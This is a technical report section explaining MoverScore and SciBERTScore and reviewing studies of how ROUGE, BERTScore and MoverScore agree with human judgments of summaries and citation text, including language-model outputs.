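In BERTScore, several candidate words can match the same reference word, even if another reference word has no real counterpart. *MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) proposed a metric that has to account for every word of both texts. Like BERTScore, it uses contextual embeddings, but it compares them with earth mover's distance.

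### Earth mover's distance

The earth mover's distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If one distribution is heaps of earth and the other is holes with the same total volume, the distance is the least total work needed to fill every hole, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) traces its use on texts to the *word mover's distance* of 2015. In that metric, each candidate word is a heap, each reference word is a hole, and words with similar vectors are close together.

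Suppose the candidate's words have weights p₁ to pₘ and the reference's words have weights q₁ to qₙ. The weights of each text add up to 1, however long it is. Moving one unit of weight from candidate word i to reference word j costs Cᵢⱼ, and a plan moves the amount Fᵢⱼ. The problem is then to

minimize Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ = pᵢ for every candidate word i

Σᵢ Fᵢⱼ = qⱼ for every reference word j

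Fᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The first constraint requires each candidate word to send out all its weight, and the second requires each reference word to receive exactly its own weight. A word may split its weight among several partners. For example, the five words of the candidate "people like visiting places abroad" have a weight of 0.20 each, and the four words of the reference "people like foreign cars" have 0.25 each. Even if "people" in the candidate sends all its weight to "people" in the reference, the reference word still needs another 0.05 from other candidate words.

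### The two-word example

The example from the BERTScore section has a candidate with the tokens c and d and a reference with a and b. With 1 minus the cosine similarity as the cost, the costs are:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each token has a weight of 0.5. If c sends an amount t to a, the constraints determine the rest: c sends 0.5 − t to b, while d sends 0.5 − t to a and t to b. The total cost is

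0.1t + 0.4(0.5 − t) + 0.2(0.5 − t) + 0.8t = 0.3 + 0.3t

This is lowest when t is 0, so the best plan pairs c with b and d with a. The average distance is then 0.30, so the average similarity is 0.70, compared with a BERTScore F1 of 0.80. The plan doesn't use the closest match in the table, c with a, because d would then have to be paired with b, at a distance of 0.8.

In *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020) show that BERTScore recall is the solution to the same problem with one of the two constraints removed. Removing a constraint cannot lower the best average similarity, so with equal weights and this cost, the transport result is never higher than BERTScore's precision or recall, which are 0.85 and 0.75 here.

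The extra constraint matters most when a candidate repeats itself or leaves something out. Suppose that a reference makes two points, a and b, whose vectors have a similarity of 0.5, and ignore the effect of context on the vectors:

| Candidate | Reference | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | BERTScore F1 | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a | a b | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| a | a b | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
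| a b | a | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| a b a b | a b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Transport gives a lower score than F1 to a candidate that repeats one point or omits the other, because half of the candidate's weight has to go to b. But the third row shows that it deducts just as much for an additional point, even a correct one. It also does not penalize repeating every point equally, as in the last row, because each point's share of the weight stays the same, whereas ROUGE-1 F1 would fall to 0.67.

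### How MoverScore represents and weights words

Zhao and colleagues take their vectors from a BERT model with extra training on the MNLI sentence pairs. At each position in the vectors, they take the average, minimum and maximum over the last five of the model's twelve layers, then join the results into one vector three times as long. If the five layers have the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 at some position, the combined vector contains 3, 1 and 7. On translations, this did about as well as the best single layer, so users don't have to find out which layer is best.

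Each token's weight is its inverse document frequency (idf) divided by the text's total idf, so the weights add up to 1. In the BERTScore section, a and b had idf values of 0.69 and 4.61, which become weights of 0.13 and 0.87. If c and d still have weights of 0.5 each, c sends all its weight to b, while d sends 0.13 to a and 0.37 to b. The average similarity falls from 0.70 to 0.48 because most of the weight now goes to b, the reference token that the candidate matches badly.

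BERTScore calculates idf from the references alone, while MoverScore calculates it from the references for reference words and from the candidates for candidate words. If a researcher scores each system separately, the same sentence can get different word weights, and therefore a different score, depending on what else the system wrote.

MoverScore can also compare bigrams, representing each pair of adjacent words by the idf-weighted sum of their vectors. This lets "imported cars" move to "foreign cars" as a unit. Word order within a pair has little effect, because swapping the words changes the sum only through the effect of context on their vectors. If the whole sentence is treated as one n-gram, the method compares just two sentence vectors. That version agreed less well with human ratings of translations, at 0.667 compared with 0.743 for both single words and bigrams.

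The software drops punctuation and keeps only the first piece of any word that BERT splits. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) point out in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* that this can act like stemming, for example by reducing "smarter" to "smart". It can also reduce "unhappy" to "un", though the vector for "un" still carries some information from its context. Zhao and colleagues also remove stop words for summaries.

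### From a distance to a score

Better candidates have a lower distance but should get a higher score. Zhao and colleagues define the distance but give no formula for turning it into a score. *BioPars* (2025), which presents a language model for Persian biomedical text, defines MoverScore as the distance itself, so a perfect match would get 0.

The cost in MoverScore is also the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two vectors, not 1 minus their cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, the two are related by

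distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

In the two-word example with equal weights, the best pairing stays the same, but its distance rises from 0.30 to 0.76. A program that reports 1 − distance would print 0.24, and one that reports 1 / (1 + distance) would print 0.57. Both conversions rank texts in the same order, but a reader who doesn't know which one a program uses can't interpret its numbers.

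### The original tests

Zhao and colleagues tested MoverScore on four tasks. The table shows how well the single-word version, BERTScore and a lexical overlap metric correlate with human ratings. The data-to-text correlations are Spearman and the rest are Pearson.

| Task | Lexical overlap metric | BERTScore | MoverScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English, average of seven languages | 0.610 (METEOR++) | 0.719 | 0.743 |
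| Summaries from 2008, content coverage | 0.747 (ROUGE-1) | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| Summaries from 2009, content coverage | 0.808 (ROUGE-1) | 0.823 | 0.831 |
| Summaries from 2008, overall quality | 0.703 (ROUGE-1) | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| Summaries from 2009, overall quality | 0.704 (ROUGE-1) | 0.739 | 0.754 |
| Image captions, whole systems | 0.606 (METEOR) | 0.809 (recall) | 0.813 |
| Data-to-text, BAGEL, informativeness | 0.251 (METEOR) | 0.267 | 0.285 |
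| Data-to-text, SFHOTEL, informativeness | 0.111 (METEOR) | 0.163 | 0.207 |

MoverScore came first in every row, but usually by a small margin. On summaries, it beat ROUGE-1 by only 0.01 to 0.05. The summaries came from more than 50 systems a year, and each had four references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ROUGE did well because these summaries were extractive, so the test gives little evidence of how fairly MoverScore scores reworded summaries.

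The translation results are more informative about rewording. Sentence-level BLEU scored bad German-to-English translations low, as it should, but it also scored many good ones too low. MoverScore separated the good translations from the bad much more clearly. This is consistent with the idea that word matching scores good rewordings too low, although Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how much each translation reworded its reference.

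Data-to-text generation turns structured information, such as details of a hotel, into a sentence. None of the metrics reached a correlation of 0.3 on this task. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the embeddings represent names and numbers poorly, and a wrong name or number is a serious error in such a sentence.

The choice of embeddings mattered much more than the use of transport. With word2vec's fixed vectors, the average correlation for translation was 0.471, slightly below BLEU's 0.481. BERT raised it to 0.725, and the extra training on MNLI raised it to 0.743. Without that training, MoverScore's lead over BERTScore was just 0.006.

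### Is transport better than greedy matching?

BERTScore's way of pairing words is known as *greedy matching*. Zhang and colleagues replied to the MoverScore results by giving both methods the same improvements, one after another. These are the average correlations with human ratings for the seven languages in the translation test:

| Settings | Transport, single words | Greedy matching, F1 |
|---|---|---|
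| Plain BERT, equal weights | 0.698 | 0.717 |
| With idf weights | 0.713 | 0.718 |
| With idf weights and MNLI training | 0.726 | 0.732 |
| With combined layers as well | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| Also without punctuation and later word pieces | 0.737 | 0.739 |

Greedy matching has the higher average in every row. With all the improvements, it did better for five languages, and transport did better for Turkish and Chinese. The idf weights helped transport much more than greedy matching, probably because transport has to match the full weight of every "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues concluded that transport had no clear advantage.

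Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues all had a stake in the result, but the MoverScore paper contains similar evidence. With the same BERT layer, each method had the higher correlation for two of four languages, and the correlations never differed by more than 0.005. Chen, Belouadi and Eger also found little difference, although Eger had helped to develop MoverScore. With the same BERT model, both metrics averaged 0.718 on the 2017 translations, and BERTScore was slightly ahead on those from 2015, 2016 and 2018.

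Chen, Belouadi and Eger reproduced the summarization figures, but their data-to-text correlations were 28% lower on average than those reported. On image captions, MoverScore reached at most 0.71 instead of the reported 0.813, while BERTScore recall reached 0.85. They could not rule out mistakes of their own, because the original scripts for these two tasks were not public. They suspect that the developers had prepared the texts in ways the MoverScore paper didn't describe.

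Transport also takes longer to compute. Doubling the length of both texts multiplies the work by about four for greedy matching and by more than eight for exact transport. Chen, Ding and colleagues consider exact transport too slow for texts of more than a few hundred words, which would include many answers from language models. They propose a faster approximation that spreads each word's weight more evenly over its possible partners. On the 2017 translations, its correlation with human ratings was on average more than two points out of 100 higher than that of exact transport, so the optimal plan does not necessarily reflect human judgment best.

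### Reading small differences

MoverScores can fall within a narrow range for two reasons. One is the conversion from distance to score. If a program reports 1 / (1 + distance), vectors of length 1 can only produce scores between 0.33 and 1. Suppose the matched words all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 for an unrelated text and 0.75 for a good paraphrase. The two texts would score 0.50 and 0.59. A gap of 0.02 between two systems would then be almost a quarter of the difference between those scores, though it might look negligible on a scale from 0 to 1.

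The other reason is that even random words have similar contextual embeddings. Chen, Ding and colleagues found that this similarity rises in the later layers of most models they examined, and MoverScore uses the last five layers. They reduced the similarity by subtracting the average vector of a batch of texts from every word's vector. This raised several embedding-based metrics' Pearson correlations with human ratings of sentence similarity by 3.4 points on average.

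Different settings may also explain a small gap between two published scores. The software's page on libraries.io, *MoverScore*, recommends a version based on DistilBERT, a smaller model, for speed and the original version for reproducing the paper's results. Users can also turn off the idf weights or supply their own list of stop words. Repro's *Zhao et al. (2019)*, which documents a program that runs the original code, describes one version with the default settings and another that removes stop words for summaries. Chen, Belouadi and Eger found that the best settings for English were rarely the best for other languages. Results for Turkish and Russian were especially sensitive to how the software handled word pieces.

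The meaning of a high score also depends on the reference. *YESciEval* used MoverScore and seven other metrics to compare four language models' answers to scientific questions with each other, without human references. A high score therefore shows that two models answered alike, but both could be wrong. The answers also drew on the same abstracts, which would make them similar anyway. On the biomedical questions, answers by Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B had a ROUGE-1 of 0.58 and a BERTScore of about 0.9. *YESciEval* takes such BERTScores as a sign that the answers were close in meaning, but if the scores came from BERTScore's default English model, 0.9 would rescale to only about 0.41.

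## SciBERTScore and the scoring of scientific text

SciBERTScore is a version of BERTScore that takes its embeddings from SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. The matching and averaging steps stay the same. Researchers use it on abstracts, citation sentences and other scientific writing, where a general model such as BERT may have poor embeddings for technical terms.

### What SciBERT changes

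*SciBERT* (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019) keeps BERT's design and size but is trained on the full text of 1.14 million papers, 82% of them biomedical and 18% from computer science, instead of general text such as Wikipedia. The training sets are about the same size, with 3.17 billion tokens for SciBERT and 3.3 billion for BERT.

SciBERT also has its own vocabulary, the list of words and word pieces it uses as tokens. Its vocabulary and BERT's each have about 30,000 entries, but they overlap by only 42%. Terms common in scientific papers are more likely to be single tokens in SciBERT's vocabulary, while BERT may split them.

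Splitting a word into pieces affects its weight in the score because BERTScore averages over tokens. Suppose the reference is "diabetic nephropathy worsened" and the candidate is "diabetic kidney disease worsened", which means the same. "Diabetic" and "worsened" match perfectly, and the best match for "nephropathy" has a similarity of 0.6. If "nephropathy" is one token, recall is (1 + 0.6 + 1) / 3 = 0.87. If the model splits it into four pieces and each has a best match of 0.6, recall is (1 + 4 × 0.6 + 1) / 6 = 0.73. The paraphrase loses more points because the term it replaced now counts four times. Splitting can also wrongly raise a score. "Nephropathy" and "neuropathy", a nerve disease, could end in the same piece, and those pieces would probably match closely.

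The training text seems to matter more than the vocabulary. Beltagy and colleagues compared SciBERT with BERT on tasks such as finding disease names and classifying citations. After further training on each task, SciBERT scored 2.11 points higher on average, and its vocabulary accounted for only about 0.60 of those points.

BERTScore uses a model's vectors without further training. When Beltagy and colleagues also left the vectors unchanged, SciBERT outscored BERT by 3.59 points on biomedical tasks and 1.13 on computer science tasks. On one computer science task, identifying why a paper cites another, SciBERT scored 1.3 points lower than BERT. Beltagy and colleagues still trained a classifier on top of the vectors, so their results show that the vectors contain useful information, but not that terms with similar meanings have a high cosine similarity.

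SciBERT was trained on passages of up to 512 tokens, so long summaries remain a problem, as they are for BERTScore's default model. SciBERT splits fewer scientific terms into multiple tokens than BERT does, so slightly more scientific text should fit within the limit.

### One name, many settings

Gabriel, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) made early use of SciBERTScore in *Discourse Understanding and Factual Consistency in Abstractive Summarization*. Their systems generated the abstract of a computational linguistics paper from its introduction. The basic system, built on GPT-2, generated several candidates and kept the most likely one. In two other versions, a second model helped choose the abstract, based on either how naturally the sentences followed one another or whether key phrases appeared in the introduction.

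| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | SciBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older summarization model | 23.24 | 57.86 | 59.13 |
| Basic system | 37.05 | 61.71 | 62.80 |
| Chosen for sentence order | 36.70 | 61.87 | 63.10 |
| Chosen for key phrases | 37.23 | 62.09 | 63.21 |

SciBERTScore is about one point higher than BERTScore in every row and ranks the systems in the same order, so it adds little here.

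ROUGE-L may understate the quality of the sentence-order version. Its ROUGE-L is lower than the basic system's, but both embedding-based scores are higher. Human raters also judged it more abstractive more often than the basic system (38% of judgments against 20%, with the rest ties) and preferred it overall by 31% to 25%. However, the differences in the automatic scores are tiny, and each human result rests on 50 abstracts selected partly because the raters agreed about them. The rated abstracts were also generated from much shorter inputs than the abstracts that the metrics scored.

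Jung, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Intent-Controllable Citation Text Generation*, added SciBERTScore to make up for ROUGE's weaknesses when scoring sentences that cite another paper. Their six models scored between 61.8 and 63.8, and they noted that the best result was close to those of Gabriel and colleagues. That comparison is hard to interpret because the best citation sentences had a ROUGE-L of 17, compared with 37 for the best abstracts. The SciBERTScore values are comparable only if the two studies used the same settings, in which case the metric gave nearly equal values to texts with very different amounts of shared wording.

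Jung and colleagues also asked 30 graduate students to rate sentences from four of the models on 32 examples. The model with the highest SciBERTScore, 63.82, wrote a correct and specific citation 50% of the time by the students' ratings. Another model scored 63.37 and did so 65% of the time. ROUGE-1 ranked these two models in the same order. The students didn't judge similarity to the original sentence, though, so a good citation that made a different point could fairly get a low score.

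Later work uses the name loosely. *Advancements in Scientific Controllable Text Generation Methods* (2023), a survey, describes a "SciBERT Score" as accounting for a text's relevance and coherence, though a metric that matches individual tokens probably can't measure coherence well. In 2026, Guo and colleagues reported a "SciBERT" score for analyses of scientific tables and figures, in a column headed "BERT".

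SciBERTScore has no standard settings. Beltagy and colleagues trained four versions of SciBERT, with or without capital letters and with either BERT's original vocabulary or one built from scientific text. Each version has 12 layers, and a user can turn idf weighting on or off, which makes 96 possible scores before any rescaling. Jung and colleagues describe their version in one sentence and don't say which layer they used.

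### Why word overlap struggles with scientific text

Scientific writers often have several names for the same thing. Cohan and Goharian (2016), in *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles*, give an example from four human summaries of a biomedical article. Three summaries mention "IDH1/2", and two mention "isocitrate dehydrogenase 1 & 2", the full name of the same enzymes. ROUGE counts little or no overlap between the two names. Papers are also long, so summary writers have more to choose from and leave more out.

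Cohan and Goharian tested ROUGE on 20 biomedical articles with four human summaries each. They ran nine summarization systems and asked two annotators to mark the important phrases in the human summaries. Each phrase's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. A candidate summary's *pyramid score* is the total weight of its phrases, divided by the highest total possible with that many phrases.

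In the enzyme example, "cell mutation" has a weight of 4, "IDH1/2" a weight of 3 and "TET2" a weight of 1. A candidate with these three phrases has a total of 8. The three heaviest phrases in the example add up to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the candidate scores 8/9, or 0.89.

Cohan and Goharian also proposed a metric, SERA, which uses each summary as a search query in a collection of biomedical articles. If the candidate and a human summary share three of their top five results, the SERA score is 0.6. A candidate can therefore get credit for using different terms if they lead to the same articles. The table shows correlations with the pyramid scores, using F1 for ROUGE.

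| Metric | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.454 | 0.174 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.454 | 0.261 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.816 | 0.696 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.878 | 0.841 |
| SERA, top five results | 0.823 | 0.941 |

Cohan and Goharian conclude that ROUGE is not very reliable for scientific summaries. The table supports this for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but ROUGE-3 had the highest Pearson correlation of all 33 metrics they tested, including every version of SERA. One possible reason is that many technical terms are two or three words long. A candidate that matches "DNA methylation" has probably named the right concept, while one that matches only "DNA" may be about something else. With nine systems, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the true values could be quite different.

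The study is also weak evidence about rewording by language models, because all nine systems selected existing sentences. The human scores may depend on wording too, because the annotators listed "IDH1/2" and the enzymes' full name as separate phrases. A candidate earns 3 for the abbreviation but only 2 for the full name.

### A test on paragraphs from language models

*Systematic Task Exploration with LLMs* (Şahinuç, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) compared ROUGE-L, BERTScore and SciBERTScore on text from the language models Llama 2-Chat 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models wrote paragraphs for the related-work sections of computational linguistics papers, with each paragraph about a single cited paper. The reference was the paragraph published in the citing paper.

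For the human evaluation, the researchers sampled 30 references and had two models generate a paragraph for each, using two prompts, for a total of 120 paragraphs. One prompt contained the abstracts of both papers. The other added a sentence about the purpose of the citation and an example of how another paper had cited the same work. GPT-3.5 listed the basic facts in each reference, and people checked the lists. Annotators then marked which facts each generated paragraph mentioned, without knowing which model or prompt had produced it. On average, the paragraphs covered 35% to 49% of the facts, depending on the model and prompt.

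The table shows each metric's Pearson correlation with fact coverage. It includes BLEURT, the metric trained on human ratings. The 95% intervals are approximate and are calculated as if the 120 paragraphs were independent.

| Metric | Correlation | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.103 | 0.265 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
| BERTScore | 0.253 | 0.005 | 0.08 to 0.41 |
| SciBERTScore | 0.232 | 0.010 | 0.06 to 0.39 |
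| BLEURT | 0.289 | 0.001 | 0.12 to 0.44 |

The embedding-based metrics correlated significantly with coverage and ROUGE-L did not, as one would expect if the embedding-based metrics handle reworded text better. But the correlations are low. BERTScore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in coverage, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular paragraph contains the right facts.

It's also unclear whether BERTScore really did better than ROUGE-L. Their intervals overlap considerably, but the difference could still be real because both metrics scored the same paragraphs. Şahinuç and colleagues found that the two metrics are highly correlated. A test that allows for this gives a p-value for the difference of about 0.03 if the correlation is 0.7 for these paragraphs, and about 0.10 if it is 0.5. The real uncertainty is larger because each group of four paragraphs shares a reference,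 so the scores aren't independent.

SciBERTScore showed no advantage over BERTScore. Two explanations are plausible. Most of SciBERT's training papers were biomedical, whereas these paragraphs were about computational linguistics. SciBERT is also fairly small, and if the BERTScores came from the default English model, RoBERTa-large, the difference in size could have hidden any benefit from scientific training. To isolate the effect of scientific training, a study would have to compare SciBERT with the BERT model of the same size, on the same texts and at the same layer.

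The human ratings measure only how well a paragraph covers the reference's facts, so false statements and irrelevant additions don't lower them. Across the full experiment, the models' paragraphs averaged 126 and 143 words, compared with 83 for the references, and longer paragraphs tended to get lower scores on all four metrics in the table. A long paragraph could therefore mention more of the facts and still score lower on the metrics, which may have weakened the correlations.

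Some references also contained details missing from the abstracts, which the models had little chance of covering. Since the correlations pool all 120 paragraphs, they partly reflect how easy each reference was to match, as well as how good each paragraph was.

The metrics were more useful for comparing prompts. The longer prompt raised average coverage from 40% to 45% for Llama 2-Chat and from 35% to 49% for GPT-3.5, and generally raised the automatic scores too. One caveat is that another model had written the sentence about the citation's purpose with access to the reference, though Şahinuç and colleagues checked and found that this sentence revealed little of the reference's wording.

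Of the studies in this report, the one by Şahinuç and colleagues compares the three metrics on language-model text most directly. It doesn't measure whether the metrics score reworded text too low, because it didn't compare heavily and lightly reworded paragraphs with equal coverage. The two models are also several generations old, and current models may reword their sources more or less than these did.

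#### What people scored on the same task

Three annotators also wrote paragraphs for the 30 references themselves, from the same information as the models and without seeing the originals.

| What the writers saw | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | SciBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abstracts | 14.16 | 85.69 | 61.20 |
| Abstracts, purpose and example | 16.25 | 85.88 | 61.81 |

A ROUGE-L of 15 therefore does not indicate that a model writes worse than a person with the same information. Trained models reach similar scores on related tasks. In *CiteBench*, Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) scored systems on five test sets of citation texts, and the best ROUGE-L on each was between 13.6 and 16.5.

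The low human scores are only partly due to wording. Şahinuç and colleagues also used TRUE, which automatically checks whether one text supports another. Only three of the 30 human paragraphs written from abstracts alone passed as supported by the reference, as did four of those written with the extra information. TRUE can make mistakes, but the writers probably often included different content from the original authors.

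### Comparing scores from different models

The human paragraphs scored about 24 points higher on BERTScore than on SciBERTScore, although the texts were the same. Published scores vary in the same way:

| Study | Texts scored | BERTScore | SciBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues | Generated abstracts | 58 to 62 | 59 to 63 |
| Jung and colleagues | Generated citation sentences | not reported | 62 to 64 |
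| Funkquist and colleagues | Generated citation texts, most systems | 70 to 79 | not reported |
| Şahinuç and colleagues | Human-written citation paragraphs | 86 | 61 to 62 |

Gabriel and colleagues reported a SciBERTScore one point above BERTScore, while Şahinuç and colleagues reported one 24 points below it. Most of this difference comes from the BERTScores, which suggests that the two studies computed BERTScore with different models. A BERTScore of 86 is typical of RoBERTa-large. Unrelated web sentences average 83 with that model. The scores from Funkquist and colleagues are lower than this, so they probably come from yet another model.

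These differences make it risky to read a score as a percentage. Guo and colleagues listed their "SciBERT" score as "semantic accuracy" and took results of about 60% or less as evidence that a model had substantial difficulty with scientific analysis. If their score is on a similar scale to the SciBERTScores in the table, 60 is close to what people scored on citation paragraphs. The models may well have had difficulty, and Guo and colleagues found errors in individual answers, but a score near 60 doesn't show that they did.

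Changing the model can affect more than the scale. *Investigating the originality of scientific papers across time and domain* (2025) calculated a measure of papers' originality with both BERT and SciBERT. The two sets of values were only loosely correlated, and the SciBERT values were closer together. The agreement was weaker in the life sciences than in technology and the physical sciences. The measure doesn't compare a candidate with a reference, so these results can't show which model would make a better BERTScore. They do suggest that switching to SciBERT could change which texts score highest, although it didn't for the four systems that Gabriel and colleagues compared.

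### Summaries of whole papers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation*, tested BERTScore and ROUGE-L, but not SciBERTScore, on 500 generated abstracts of 100 papers. Half the papers were from biomedicine and the other half mainly from physics, mathematics and computer science. Two annotators with doctorates compared each generated abstract with the original on four facets, namely background, method, results and conclusion. In the overall human score, background counts for a third as much as each of the other facets.

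ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the other existing metrics had Spearman correlations below 0.4 with the human scores. Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed a facet-based metric, in which a language model extracts the four facets from both abstracts and then rates how well they agree. Its best version had a correlation of 0.69. This probably overstates the method's advantage, because the language model followed the same scoring scheme as the annotators, while ROUGE and BERTScore were designed to measure something else. But GPT-4 did much worse when it rated whole abstracts at once, so dividing the task seems to help.

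These are the average scores for the biomedical papers. The "no long copying" versions could not copy any run of six words from the paper.

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.222 | 0.841 | 0.770 |
| LongT5 | 0.283 | 0.853 | 0.724 |
| LongT5, no long copying | 0.235 | 0.841 | 0.679 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.211 | 0.841 | 0.678 |
| BigBird, no long copying | 0.213 | 0.838 | 0.632 |
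| BigBird | 0.224 | 0.832 | 0.619 |

People ranked Llama 2 first, but ROUGE-L and BERTScore both gave a higher score to LongT5, a smaller model trained for summarization. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that BERTScore still depends heavily on shared wording. Across all six systems, though, BERTScore's ranking is closer to the human one than ROUGE-L's is. The Spearman correlation between the average metric and human scores is about 0.82 for BERTScore and 0.31 for ROUGE-L. With only six systems, neither correlation is statistically significant, and BERTScore gives three of the systems the same score to four decimal places.

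The restriction on copying gives a rough test of whether ROUGE-L understates the quality of reworded summaries. For BigBird, the restriction lowered ROUGE-L from 0.224 to 0.213, but the human score and BERTScore both rose slightly. ROUGE-L therefore fell for summaries that people liked at least as much. For LongT5, all three scores fell, so at least some of the drop in ROUGE-L reflected worse summaries. The test is rough because the changes for BigBird are small and come from 50 papers, and because limiting copying from the paper doesn't necessarily make a summary less like the reference abstract.

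GPT-3.5's low ROUGE-L score is probably partly unfair and partly fair. It used more common words than the other systems, which would reduce its overlap with a technical abstract even where the meaning was the same. It also included far fewer numbers and often left out important statistics, and a scientific summary should lose points for that.

A small change in a technical term can also reverse a finding. One generated conclusion linked low zinc levels to "hypervitaminosis" D (too much of the vitamin) when the correct word was "hypovitaminosis" (too little). It got the lowest possible human rating. ROUGE-1 would count the error as one mismatched word, just as it would a harmless synonym. An embedding-based metric could deduct even less, because the two words occur in similar contexts and may share most of their subword tokens.

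## What studies of large language model outputs show

Researchers first tested ROUGE mainly on summaries that copied whole sentences, so those results are weak evidence of how well it scores text from language models. Some studies of language model outputs include readers' ratings, but others only compare metrics with one another, which can't establish whether a low score is unfair.

### Do metrics fail as summaries improve?

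Before today's language models existed, Peyrard (2019) pointed out in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* that researchers were still testing metrics on human ratings from 2008 and 2009, although summarizers had improved since then. A metric that ranked the mediocre summaries from those years as people did might not rank better summaries as people would.

Peyrard had no human ratings of better summaries and so compared the metrics with each other. A search algorithm produced 160,523 summaries, ranging from random ones to ones that scored as high as possible on one of five metrics. Peyrard then kept those that beat LexRank, a standard extractive system, on at least one metric. Kendall's tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 on the old human-rated summaries but −0.19 on the high-scoring ones, which means the two metrics ranked more pairs of summaries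 in opposite orders than in the same order. Tau between ROUGE-2 and a version of ROUGE that uses fixed word embeddings fell from 0.64 to 0.02.

The selection rule probably caused part of this drop. It admits summaries that only one metric rates highly and removes those that every metric rates low, so metrics that agree well overall will agree less on the remaining summaries.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, found a simpler explanation, which is that summaries with similar scores are hard to rank, whether they are good or bad. They divided the range of scores into thirds and added BERTScore and MoverScore to the comparison. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the tau between BERTScore and ROUGE-2 was 0.70 over the whole range, but only 0.32 in the bottom third, 0.41 in the middle and 0.36 at the top. On a sample of Peyrard's summaries,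 ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L even agreed best in the top third.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that metrics agreed less with each other when the reference used more words that the article did not contain. This suggests caution with abstractive datasets, although all the candidate summaries in their study were extractive. Neither study collected human ratings of its generated summaries, so neither could show which metric was right when two disagreed.

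### Readers preferred GPT-3, but the metrics did not

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) reports human ratings of a large language model's summaries and compares three systems. GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) received only the article and an instruction to summarize it in a given number of sentences. BRIO was *fine-tuned*, meaning it was a language model trained further on one task, in this case on many articles paired with their reference summaries. T0 also worked from instructions, but its training had included standard summarization datasets.

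Goyal and colleagues ran the human test on 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022. Three people read all three summaries of each article and chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The 2022 articles had no reference summaries, so the metric scores come from older articles, 500 from each standard test set. The test set used for the BBC is XSum, which consists of BBC articles.

| Articles and system | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | MoverScore |
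|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 0.25 | 0.858 | 0.216 |
| CNN, BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 0.31 | 0.864 | 0.261 |
| CNN, T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 0.25 | 0.859 | 0.238 |
| BBC, GPT-3 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 | 0.19 | 0.869 | 0.197 |
| BBC, BRIO | 20% | 56% | 41.0 | 0.39 | 0.901 | 0.372 |
| BBC, T0 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 | 0.34 | 0.896 | 0.340 |

Readers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but their ROUGE-L scores were 7 points below BRIO's on CNN articles and 20 points below on BBC articles. Earlier researchers had treated a gap of 5 or more ROUGE points as a fairly safe sign of a better system.

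BERTScore and MoverScore made the same error, ranking GPT-3 last of the three on both sets of articles. The BERTScore gap on the BBC articles was only 0.032, but it would be about 0.19 after rescaling if the scores came from the default English model.

The comparison is partly limited because readers and metrics judged different articles, and readers chose the summary they would like to see while browsing the web, which isn't the same as judging semantic adequacy. Readers also often disagreed, and all three chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. On the other hand, the researchers helped BRIO by replacing its worst summaries with better ones where they could, after its BBC version produced very poor output for around 30% of the articles.

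GPT-3's ROUGE-L fell furthest below the other models' on BBC articles, where it copied more from the source than they did, so rewording the article can't explain that gap. On these articles, 16% of GPT-3's words did not occur in the source, compared with 25% for BRIO and 26% for T0. On CNN articles, the share was 16% for GPT-3 and 12% for BRIO. The reference summaries in XSum, the dataset of BBC articles, reword their articles more than CNN's do, so a summary that stays close to the article is likely to share fewer words with the reference.

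### How fine-tuned systems learn the reference's style

During fine-tuning, a model receives an article and predicts its reference summary word by word. Training makes the reference's actual words more probable. Over many such pairs, the model learns what the references have in common, including their length, phrasing and the kinds of facts they select. Like the CNN and Daily Mail references, for example, BRIO's CNN summaries consisted of short sentences with many names and figures, taken largely from the start of the article.

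The test set's references follow the same conventions, so a fine-tuned system matches more of their words even if readers would prefer another kind of summary. GPT-3's prompt specified only the number of sentences.

XSum gives fine-tuned systems a further advantage. Its reference is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset removes from the text to be summarized. If the opening contains a fact that the rest of the article lacks, a careful summarizer can't include it. A fine-tuned system can learn to guess such facts, which raises its ROUGE score when the guess is correct but misleads the reader when it is wrong. Readers who chose BRIO as the worst system on BBC articles often mentioned misleading or incorrect information.

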